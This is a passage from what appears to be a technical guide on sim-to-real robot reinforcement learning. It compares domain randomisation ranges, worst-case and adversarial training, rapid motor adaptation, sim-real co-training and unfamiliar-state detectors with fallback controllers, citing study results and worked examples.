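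The policies trained without variation scored higher on the average that randomised training was meant to maximise. Randomised training could have produced those policies but failed to find any as good, so a necessary compromise cannot explain this result. The randomised agents did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere. When the researchers changed the friction range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method they compared.

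The third drawback is that the agent gets less practice in each setting. If a designer doubles the width of the ranges from which five environment parameters are independently drawn, only one episode in 32 still falls inside all five original ranges. The loss of useful practice is smaller than this suggests, because a neural network can apply some of what it learns in one setting to similar ones, but the loss still grows quickly with the number of parameters varied.

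### Why variation sometimes helps even there

No policy can score higher in the nominal environment than one that is optimal there. So if randomised training produces a higher nominal score than ordinary training, ordinary training must not have found an optimal policy.

Packer and colleagues found that agents trained with random constants sometimes did better in the default environment than agents trained only in it. They suggest that variation can stabilise training enough for the algorithm to find a better policy. Their PPO agents with recurrent networks, which remember earlier steps, fit this pattern. Averaged over six tasks, these agents succeeded 26.5% of the time when trained and tested in the default version, but 41.0% when trained and tested in the random version, even though that version varied.

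A designer whose agent will never leave its simulator may still want to try varying the environment a little to help the agent learn, and can check the nominal score to see whether it worked.

### Wider ranges did not reliably transfer better

Hamed and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 control tasks, training with no variation and with four increasingly wide parameter ranges. The table shows how far each parameter could differ from its default value.

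| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% | 15–30% below or above |
| Damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% | 30–50% below or 50–100% above |
| Motor strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% | 15–30% below or above |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% | 30–50% below or above |
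| Link length | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% | 5–15% below or above |

One test used 15 environments close to the nominal one, drawn from the narrow ranges. The other used 15 drawn from the shifted ranges in the last column. The shifted values all fall within the broad and extensive training ranges but outside the narrow ones.

Close to the nominal environment, narrow randomisation often beat training without variation, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. In the shifted test, broad and extensive randomisation covered the test conditions but did not consistently beat narrow or moderate randomisation. On the finger-spin task, narrow randomisation did well under shift with all three algorithms. Randomisation substantially improved SAC on two walking-robot tasks, but broader ranges lowered performance for several other algorithm-task pairs.

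One reason may be that a training range can include the test conditions and still provide very little practice in them. If training draws the five parameters independently, all five fall in the shifted ranges in only about 3% of broad episodes and 0.2% of extensive ones. All five fall in the narrow ranges in only about one extensive episode in 600.

The study is a limited guide to real robots because it used the same simulator for training and testing. For each transfer result, the researchers also selected the best of several training runs, so the results do not show how often an ordinary run succeeds. The results do contradict the assumption that a policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the training range covers that environment's dynamics. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* also makes this assumption.

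### Three widths on a humanoid and five on a robot arm

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three widths for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. The table gives some of the ranges and the root-mean-square error in forward speed.

| Setting | Link masses | Motor torque constant | Delay | Speed error |
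|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Chosen | ±40% | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The researchers almost certainly measured the errors in this comparison in simulation, not on the physical robot. They do not say so in the appendix that contains the comparison, but the error for the chosen range, 0.2013 m/s, is identical to the one they report for a test in the simulator MuJoCo with nominal parameters and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s.

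The narrow range did worst, even though the matching test used nominal parameters. A likely reason is that the policies were trained in Isaac Gym and tested in MuJoCo, so the test still changed their environment. Sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the range. The comparison covered only three settings and one robot, so it supports a moderate range for this robot but not a specific percentage for others.

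*AffordSim* (2026) reports tests of policies on a real robot arm that had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. The policies learned from simulated demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. During the tests, the banana's position varied within a 10 cm window. The best policy succeeded in one of ten trials after training with a fixed position, three after training with a 10 cm window, four with 15 cm, five with 20 cm and four with 30 cm.

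The difference between four and five successes could easily be chance. The number of demonstrations also grew from 300 to 2,700 as the window widened beyond 10 cm, so the extra data may explain the benefit of a window wider than the one in use. The comparison between the fixed position and the 10 cm window is fairer because both used 300 demonstrations, but even a rise from one success to three is weak evidence with so few trials.

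### Measuring first and randomising the rest

The most direct way to keep a randomisation range small is to reduce the uncertainty it has to cover. For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) recommends first identifying the important dynamics and motor behaviour as accurately as is practical, then randomising around what remains uncertain. These lecture notes offer guidance rather than experimental evidence.

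Suppose a robot weighs 10 kg on a scale with an error of at most 0.1 kg, and it will carry loads of up to 2 kg. Training then needs to cover total masses from 9.9 to 12.1 kg. A range of ±40% chosen out of habit would run from 6 to 14 kg, and most of it would consist of masses the robot cannot have.

Lee also advises designers to preserve dependencies between parameters. If a robot picks up a load, its mass, inertia and centre of mass all change together. Drawing these values independently can combine a heavy body with an implausibly small inertia, which makes training harder and can teach the policy the wrong behaviour. Engineers should also measure the usual length and variation of delays on the robot and reproduce both in simulation.

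### Fitting the ranges to data

If recordings from the real system exist, an algorithm can choose the distribution of simulator parameters. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* describes two such methods, DROID and DROPO, which fit the distribution to a fixed set of recordings before policy training starts. The distribution concentrates on values that could explain the data but keeps some spread. The paper reports that these methods transfer better than hand-tuned uniform ranges.

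The fitted range is only as informative as the recordings, so it has the same limits as the replay test for simulators. Recordings from a new robot also don't capture the effects of wear, so the designer has to add a margin for later changes.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) argue in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* that matching recordings is only a proxy for good performance in the real environment. Their method therefore optimises that performance directly by training a policy with one distribution, scoring it in the target environment, adjusting the distribution and repeating the process.

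The optimised distribution was tested between two simulators, with MuJoCo standing in for reality. Over five runs, it improved performance by an average of 102% for the one-legged Hopper and 80% for the two-legged Walker, with smallest gains of 28% and 19%. The starting point was a crude default with the same variance for every parameter, so someone who starts with a carefully designed distribution should expect smaller gains. On a physical robot, each adjustment to the distribution would also require training a new policy and running new trials, some of them with bad policies.

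### Finding or widening the ranges in simulation

Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, consider a designer with no real data at all. Their method starts with very wide ranges, which include some impossible tasks, and shifts training towards environments where the policy earns high returns. A penalty for moving too far from the original distribution stops training from collapsing onto a few easy cases:

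max over φ of E_{z∼p}[ J_z(π) · log p_φ(z) ] − α · KL(p ‖ p_φ)

Here z stands for the simulator parameters, p is the original wide distribution and p_φ is the learned one. The KL term measures how far p_φ is from p, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

For Hopper's torso size, the method narrowed the range from between −0.1 and 0.2 to between about 0.0015 and 0.09, and seven runs gave similar results. But the learned friction range was −3 to 3, which still included physically impossible negative values. The method finds parameter values that make the simulated task solvable, and these can differ from the real robot's values.

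A designer can also start with narrow ranges, so that the problem is easy at first, and widen them as the policy improves. The best-known example is the robot hand that OpenAI researchers used to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, widened the ranges as the policy reached set levels of performance. Lee warns against widening the ranges too fast and recommends keeping some of the earlier cases in training so that the policy does not forget them.

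Widening the ranges automatically makes learning easier, but it doesn't determine how wide they should finally be. The ranges grow as the policy succeeds in simulation, whether or not the deployment site requires it. If the heaviest load measured at the site is 20% above normal, there may be no reason to keep widening the range to 60%.

### Errors for which the simulator has no parameter

Widening a range cannot help with an effect the simulator leaves out. On TOCABI, policies trained with the chosen ranges walked on the laboratory floor, but policies from all three training runs fell when the researchers fitted different feet and extra batteries and put the robot on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick.

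Cha and colleagues instead disturb the joints directly. At the start of an episode, the program creates a small neural network with random weights. The network takes in the robot's current state and outputs extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres. Because the torques depend on the state, they can resemble an unmodelled spring or sticky gear, whereas a fixed change in mass cannot. Half of the parallel simulations have no disturbance, so the policy also trains on normal walking.

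Policies from all three training runs with this method crossed the mat. In simulation, the researchers also added springs to the joints, an effect absent from training. At a commanded 0.8 m/s, the policies trained with ordinary randomisation made no progress, while those trained with random torques averaged 0.36 m/s. That is still less than half the commanded speed, so random torques helped the robot handle more kinds of error, but not all of them.

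### Training on the hardest episodes

Domain randomisation maximises an average, so a policy can earn a good score while failing in a small part of the range. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2017, instead concentrates on the worst part and so aims to maximise CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of environments. In Packer and colleagues' version, one iteration works as follows:

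1. The current policy plays 100 episodes, each in a newly drawn environment.
2. The program ranks the episodes by return.
3. It keeps the worst fraction ε and discards the rest.
4. An ordinary algorithm, such as PPO or A2C, updates the policy using only the episodes that remain.

For the first 100 iterations, ε is 1, so the policy learns from every episode. Afterwards ε is 0.1, and each update uses only ten episodes.

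Packer and colleagues tested EPOpt on the same six tasks as plain PPO and A2C. The table shows average success rates for default, interpolation and extrapolation (defined in the discussion of CartPole), in that order.

| Base algorithm and network | Without EPOpt | With EPOpt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, feed-forward | 78.2 / 70.6 / 48.4 | 85.4 / 85.2 / 59.3 |
| PPO, recurrent | 26.5 / 41.0 / 21.6 | 5.5 / 15.4 / 10.0 |
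| A2C, feed-forward | 78.1 / 76.6 / 63.7 | 2.5 / 7.7 / 2.4 |
| A2C, recurrent | 81.3 / 72.2 / 60.8 | 9.9 / 20.9 / 5.4 |

EPOpt helped in one of the four combinations, feed-forward PPO, and severely damaged training in the other three. Even with feed-forward PPO, it improved generalisation only on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and made it worse on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot. On Hopper, the interpolation score nearly doubled. The three tasks that improved all have continuous actions, such as the strength of a push, and the researchers conclude that this matters for EPOpt's success. Plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score of all the methods.

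The algorithm aims to improve performance in the worst environments, but it runs only one episode in each. A low return can result from an unlucky start or a random action in an easy environment, so the worst ten episodes need not come from the ten hardest environments. Running several episodes per environment would rank them better but require more data. The algorithm also discards the episodes in which the policy succeeded, and an agent that rarely succeeds may need those examples most.

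### Training against an adversary

Another way to concentrate on difficult cases is to train a second agent to create them. In Vinitsky and colleagues' version, this adversary adds a limited disturbance to each of the first agent's actions and earns the negative of its reward:

max over π, min over the adversary, of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ + αāₜ) ]

where aₜ is the agent's action, āₜ is the adversary's and α limits the disturbance. The designer does not have to list masses or friction values, only the form and strength of the attack.

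However, an agent can overfit to its adversary. If an adversary always blows wind at a robot from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. Vinitsky and colleagues found that agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. They addressed this by training several adversaries at once and picking one at random for each episode, so that if the agent leaned in one direction, another adversary could exploit it.

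The table gives average returns for three simulated robots. The first number in each cell is the average return across the range of mass and friction on which the domain-randomised agents trained. The second is the average return across eight new tests in which friction varied across body parts.

| Robot | Plain PPO | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
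| Hopper | 1,182 / 472 | 2,662 / 1,636 | 1,094 / 913 | 2,039 / 1,598 | 2,021 / 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,659 / 5,592 | 3,864 / 3,656 | 5,593 / 5,664 | 5,912 / 6,046 | 6,323 / 6,406 |
| Ant | 6,336 / 2,908 | 6,743 / 3,613 | 6,349 / 3,206 | 6,432 / 3,272 | 6,438 / 3,203 |

Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant, and adversaries did best on Half-Cheetah, where the first choice of friction range had worked badly. Groups of adversaries are therefore most attractive when the designer doesn't know which ranges to set. A single adversary added little on the first set of tests. On Hopper, performance in the new tests rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then tended to decline.

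Adversarial training also requires choosing a range, because α sets the strength of the attack. These adversaries act only through the agent's own motors, so they cannot reproduce every change in mass or friction. All the tests took place in simulation.

### When theory bounds the loss

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines when randomised training can be expected to work. It models the problem as a latent Markov decision process, in which the simulator draws one environment from a set at the start of each episode and does not reveal which. The best policy uses the history of the episode, because earlier observations contain clues about the environment.

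They reduce the problem of bounding the loss to the problem of designing an efficient learning algorithm. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose there are N equally likely environments, and some learning algorithm can start in any of them, without knowing which, and lose at most R in total return compared with the best policy for that environment. The algorithm chooses each action from what has happened so far, so it is itself a history-dependent policy. Randomised training looks for the history-dependent policy with the highest average return, and the optimal one must do at least as well as the algorithm. Its average shortfall is therefore at most R. No environment's shortfall can be negative, so in any single environment

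shortfall ≤ N · R

If the real environment is one of the N, this also bounds how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the real robot. With ten environments, R = 5 and episodes of 1,000 steps worth up to 1 point each, the policy scores at most 50 points less than the best policy, out of a possible 1,000. Longer episodes help because a good learner makes most of its mistakes early and then has more steps to use what it has learned.

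The argument shows that a policy can succeed in the real environment without any training there, but each of its conditions can fail in practice:

- The real environment has to be in the simulated set, which rules out effects the simulator leaves out.
- The policy needs memory. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, for instance, had none.
- Training has to find the optimal policy, or at least come close. On Half-Cheetah it did not.
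- R has to be small, so the agent must be able to identify its environment without an expensive mistake. A robot that learns about a slippery floor by breaking a leg does not meet this condition.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* reports that all the bounds its researchers know of require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, but motor commands in most robots vary continuously. The theory supports covering the plausible environments and giving the policy memory, but it does not specify how wide the simulator's parameter ranges should be.

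### Choosing a range and recognising a bad one

The evidence favours starting from measurements and testing several widths:

1. Measure the parameters that affect the task. Set each range to cover the measurement error and the changes expected in use, and keep linked parameters linked.
2. Train a specialist on the nominal values and generalists on about half, all and one and a half times that width. Repeat each kind of training several times.
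3. Score every policy at the nominal values, at points throughout the expected range and slightly beyond it. An average alone can hide a region where the policy always fails.
4. Use the break-even rule to compare the generalist's nominal loss with its gain under shift, and choose the width with the best expected result.
5. Test the chosen policy on new settings, then in a second simulator or in a short trial on the robot.

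Training a few extra specialists, each at one difficult point of the range, helps explain why a generalist fails there. Mozifian and colleagues trained specialists across a whole grid of settings. If the specialist also fails, the task may be impossible at that point. If it succeeds, the generalist's failure comes from compromising between settings or from its training.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | What to try |
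|---|---|---|
| High scores inside the range, but a sharp drop just outside it, at values the site can reach | Too narrow | Widen that parameter |
| High scores in the training simulator, low scores in a second simulator or on the robot | Too narrow, or an effect is missing | Compare recorded motions, then widen the range or add the effect |
| Slow, cautious behaviour and a nominal score well below the specialist's | Too wide | Measure more accurately and narrow the range |
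| Good scores in one part of the range, poor ones where specialists succeed | Too wide for this training method | Start narrow and widen gradually, train longer or add memory |
| Generalist and specialists all fail in one part of the range | The range may include impossible tasks | Remove that part, unless the real site includes it |

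## Adapting to the deployed environment instead of covering every case

A generalist loses performance partly because it lacks information about which environment it is in. The robot that could not sense the floor's grip walked at speed 0.8 on every floor, although the grip ranged from 0.8 to 1.2. With a reading of the grip on each floor, it could have averaged 1.0 without falling. A designer can adapt the agent to the environment where it is deployed instead of using one cautious compromise for every case. The agent can infer the hidden conditions from its recent experience, or the designer can train it further on data from the deployment site.

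### Inferring hidden conditions from recent motion

Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of inference, developed for a four-legged robot. It trains two networks in simulation, one after the other.

The first phase trains a walking policy that has information no real robot would have. The simulator supplies 17 numbers, eₜ, which describe the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers, zₜ, and the policy uses these along with the robot's current state xₜ and its previous action:

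zₜ = enc(eₜ), aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

PPO trains the encoder and the policy together, so zₜ comes to contain whatever about the conditions should change how the robot walks.

Outside the simulator, nobody can supply eₜ. The second phase therefore trains another network, the adaptation module φ, to estimate zₜ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is possible because the same command moves a loaded leg differently from an unloaded one. The simulator knows the true zₜ, so ordinary supervised learning can minimise the squared error

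‖φ(last 50 states and actions) − zₜ‖²

The simulated robot walks using the module's estimates of zₜ, which are random at first, while the program records the correct values. If the examples came only from a robot walking with the true zₜ, they would not include the stumbles that the module's errors cause. The first phase takes about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one GPU, and the second takes three hours.

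On the real robot, the weights of both networks stay fixed. The module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to choose joint positions a hundred times a second. Together they form a single policy with memory, as the theory of domain randomisation requires. In Aljalbout and colleagues' terms, the robot acts on a belief about its situation, which it updates from past actions and observations.

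Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several others in simulation. The test conditions covered slightly wider ranges than those in training, such as loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6. They also changed during each episode, about once a second on average.

| Method | Information about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |
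| Slow adaptation | Eight numbers fitted to 40,000 steps of test data | 41.7% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | No updated estimate | 52.1% |
| RMA | Estimate of the eight numbers from the last half second | 73.5% |
| Policy with the true values | The correct eight numbers | 76.2% |

A policy given the true conditions scored 13.8 points higher than domain randomisation, and RMA scored 11.1 points higher. Estimating the original 17 numbers worked less well than domain randomisation, which ignores them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this estimation is both difficult and unnecessary. A heavier load and weaker motors can have the same effect on the robot's motion, and the policy does not need to distinguish them if they require the same response.

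The slow method did worst because the conditions kept changing while it collected data. At 100 steps per second, 40,000 steps take almost seven minutes, during which the conditions change about 400 times. The test doesn't show how well this method would do on a floor that stayed the same.

On the real robot, a 12 kg Unitree A1 walking without cameras, RMA crossed foam and a mattress in every trial and stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. It carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. Without the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell but failed to move forward with more than 8 kg. Each indoor result comes from only about five trials, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

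### Further training with data from the site

Designers can also use real data to update the policy's weights. Some policies train on the deployed robot from the start, but a designer can instead combine a small amount of real data with much more practice in simulation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used two pretrained models, OpenVLA and π0.5, to control a robot arm in four tabletop tasks.

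For each task, a person steered the real arm through 20 to 50 successful demonstrations. The researchers replayed these in a simulator and used them to generate 1,000 simulated demonstrations. Training then had two stages.

1. The model learns to imitate both kinds of demonstration. The loss is α·L_sim + (1 − α)·L_real, where α is the weight on the simulated ones.
2. The model practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while still imitating the real demonstrations. The loss is L_RL + β·L_real, where β sets how strongly the real data hold the policy in place.

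The simulator matched the real bench's layout and the camera's viewpoint, but not the materials or lighting. No reinforcement learning took place on the real arm, and the weights stayed fixed during the tests.

On the real arm, π0.5's average success rate over the four tasks was 26.7% after training on real demonstrations alone, 45.9% after the first stage and 66.1% after both stages. The corresponding rates for OpenVLA were 9.1%, 40.0% and 64.0%. The researchers also tested π0.5 on pick-and-place with kinds of objects absent from training, and with the gripper starting 5 cm out of place and turned by 30°. The table gives its success rates on this task.

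| Training | Usual conditions | Unseen objects | Unseen starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| Both stages | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

Practice in simulation helped most in situations the real demonstrations did not cover, so the method both fits the site and covers variations. The reported decimals overstate the precision of the results. The pose test used 20 set-ups, so the increase from 55% to 70% is a difference of three set-ups, and the researchers tested only one trained model per method.

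On the same task, a version of π0.5 trained in simulation with heavily randomised table and background textures, then deployed directly on the real arm, succeeded in 10.9% of trials. Training on fifty real demonstrations without simulation gave 71.9%. The randomisation varied only appearance, so this result is only weak evidence about randomised physics.

Real data are slow to collect, but the method needed few of them. On the drawer-opening task, it did better with 20 real demonstrations than training on real data alone did with 200. Collecting 200 demonstrations takes about two working days. Building the simulator for all four tasks took about one day, and the computation for the drawer task ran unattended for another 11 hours.

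### Tracking in an environment that never changes

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argue that adaptation can help even when the environment stays the same. They contrast algorithms that converge to one solution with tracking algorithms, which keep adjusting to the current situation.

The simplest example is the Black and White problem. An agent wanders at random through a world with a black part and a white part, and has to predict which colour it will see. It does not know where it is, and it stores only one prediction. The layout of the world never changes.

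A simplified version shows why tracking wins. Let black count as 1 and white as 0, and suppose both are equally common overall, but each colour the agent sees differs from the previous one with probability q. After seeing colour c, the agent updates its prediction w by

w ← w + α(c − w)

If the step size α shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, w converges to 0.5. This is the best fixed prediction, and its squared error is always 0.25. If α stays at 1, the agent always predicts the last colour it saw. That prediction is wrong with probability q, so its average squared error is q. With q = 0.1, this is less than half the error of the best fixed prediction. Tracking has the lower error whenever q is below 1/4. If the colours came in random order, q would be 0.5 and tracking would have twice the error of the fixed prediction.

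Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, calls this property temporal coherence, meaning that what the agent experiences now is a good guide to what it will experience soon. She and her co-authors found the same advantage in Go. Its rules never change, but it has far too many positions for a program to judge them all accurately. A program that keeps learning during a game can concentrate on positions like the current one. Koop reports a dramatic improvement over the best static solution.

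The step size, which controls how fast the agent learns, then becomes an important choice. Sutton and colleagues found that letting an algorithm tune it had a large long-term effect in the Black and White problem, but only a small effect in a comparable problem where the agent should converge.

This is consistent with the identity argument, because the tracker beats only the fixed solutions that this agent can represent. A fixed rule with one step of memory, "predict the last colour", would do as well, and an agent that could see its position would do better. Tracking helps when the agent observes or stores too little information about its environment. In CartPole, the four observations describe the whole state, so a policy that already balances the pole perfectly gains nothing from tracking.

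### How long a bad fit lasts

By the usual definition, the tracker is badly overfitted at every moment. While it is in the black part of the world, its prediction would fail in the white part. This does little harm because the tracker changes its prediction soon after the agent crosses over.

The same holds for a narrow policy on a robot. Its generalisation gap is the same whether or not anyone can revise it, but the harm lasts only until the revision. Take the invented specialist that succeeds in 95% of episodes in the conditions it fits and 40% after a shift. Suppose conditions change every N episodes, and refitting the policy takes n episodes, after which it is back at 95%. Its average success rate is

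95 − 55·n/N

A policy that is refitted after each change does better than a generalist that succeeds 80% of the time after every change, as long as refitting takes less than 27% of the time between changes. If the policy has to try risky actions while it learns and succeeds only 20% of the time during refitting, then refitting must take less than 20% of the time between changes.

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell how it is doing. RMA does this using only the robot's joint, tilt and foot sensors, without a reward. Further training needs demonstrations or some measure of success, which may arrive late or not at all. A change in what people want is especially hard to infer, because it doesn't affect how the robot moves.

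Adaptation also requires errors that the robot can survive, however quickly the policy learns from them. Kumar and colleagues point out that even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to collect on new ground, because a robot that cannot yet walk there will fall and damage itself.

How quickly the environment changes determines which kind of adaptation is possible. Gears wear over several months, which leaves time for retraining, but a slip on oil lasts a fraction of a second, so only inference can help. Batteries change at a rate somewhere in between. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a battery's voltage depends on its temperature, age and past use as well as its load, so a single measurement of how strongly the motors respond will soon be out of date.

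### How adaptation goes wrong

An agent that learns after deployment can lose skills it had before. When Shi and colleagues removed the real demonstrations from the second stage of training, real-world success on the pick-and-place task fell from about 81% to 40%, while success in simulation kept improving. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. In the same way, a robot that keeps learning on the job may get worse on dry floors after a winter on wet ones. Mixing older data into each update can protect against this, as it did in this study.

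Learning after deployment also requires trying actions whose results are uncertain. This is harmless in a simulator, but near people or fragile goods the designer has to restrict what the agent may try. Those restrictions slow learning and may rule out the action the agent needs to discover.

Inference avoids this kind of exploration, but the inferring network is itself trained in simulation and can be wrong outside the range it trained on. A foot caught in netting might produce much the same readings as a heavy load, and pushing harder would be the wrong response. RMA did surprisingly well beyond its training, walking down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials without having practised on stairs. It sometimes failed after a sudden drop, or when rocks blocked several legs at once. Kumar and colleagues say that the training situations should include those the robot will meet, so the designer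 still has to choose the randomisation ranges.

### Detecting unfamiliar states and falling back

A designer who cannot rule out conditions beyond the policy's reach can add a detector, which hands control to a simpler controller when something looks unfamiliar. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next sensor reading from the current reading and the action.
2. Run the policy in familiar conditions that were not part of that training, and record the largest prediction error in each episode.
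3. Set a threshold that only a small share of these episodes exceed, such as 5%.
4. In use, switch to the fallback controller whenever the error exceeds the threshold.

The fallback has to be safe whatever state the robot is in when the alarm goes off. A robot arm can usually just stop, but a drone that switched off its motors in mid-air would fall. Sometimes the fallback is a person, like the operator who stopped Spot before it walked into glass.

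False alarms are the main drawback of detecting shifts. Suppose 2% of episodes are shifted, and the detector catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of normal episodes. Alarms then occur in 6.7% of episodes, and almost three quarters of them are false.

Suppose also that the fallback controller succeeds 70% of the time in any conditions and takes over at the start of the episode. Adding the detector to the invented specialist lowers the success rate by 0.05 × (95 − 70) = 1.25 points in normal episodes and raises it by 0.9 × (70 − 40) = 27 points in shifted ones. By the break-even rule, the detector is worth having if more than 1.25/28.25, or 4.4%, of episodes are shifted. At 2%, it lowers the average success rate slightly. But if a failure under shift is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, and the detector is clearly worthwhile at 2%.

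Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real shifts. The designer should measure false alarms per episode rather than per check, because a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate per check will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of episodes with 1,000 independent checks.

Unfamiliar conditions can also be harmless. The Breakout agent scored as well as usual with red blocks, so a fallback would not have helped, though a detector might well have reacted to the colour. It is worse when a policy fails in conditions that the detector classes as normal, which can happen when a mirrored camera and a change of starting positions together produce the same first observations as before.

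### Matching the policy to the conditions

The choice depends on how much the conditions vary, whether the agent can recognise them in time, and how serious a failure would be. The table is for designers who have already checked the five components and estimated how often they will shift.

| Conditions in deployment | Suitable policy | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to training for as long as the agent runs | Specialist | That nothing changes later, including the software |
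| Different from the simulator, but stable and open to measurement | Specialist, fitted to data from the site | That the data cover the whole job |
| Occasional shifts, below the break-even share, with cheap failures | Specialist | That the estimated share still holds |
| Frequent shifts that the agent cannot recognise or learn from in time | Generalist | The loss in nominal conditions |
| Frequent shifts within a known range that show up in recent motion | Adaptive, by inference | Behaviour just outside the training range |
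| Slow drift, with a reliable measure of success and affordable errors | Adaptive, by further training | That earlier skills survive each update |
| Conditions that nobody can list, with serious failures | Generalist or adaptive by inference, with a detector and a fallback | Missed shifts, false alarms and whether the fallback is safe |
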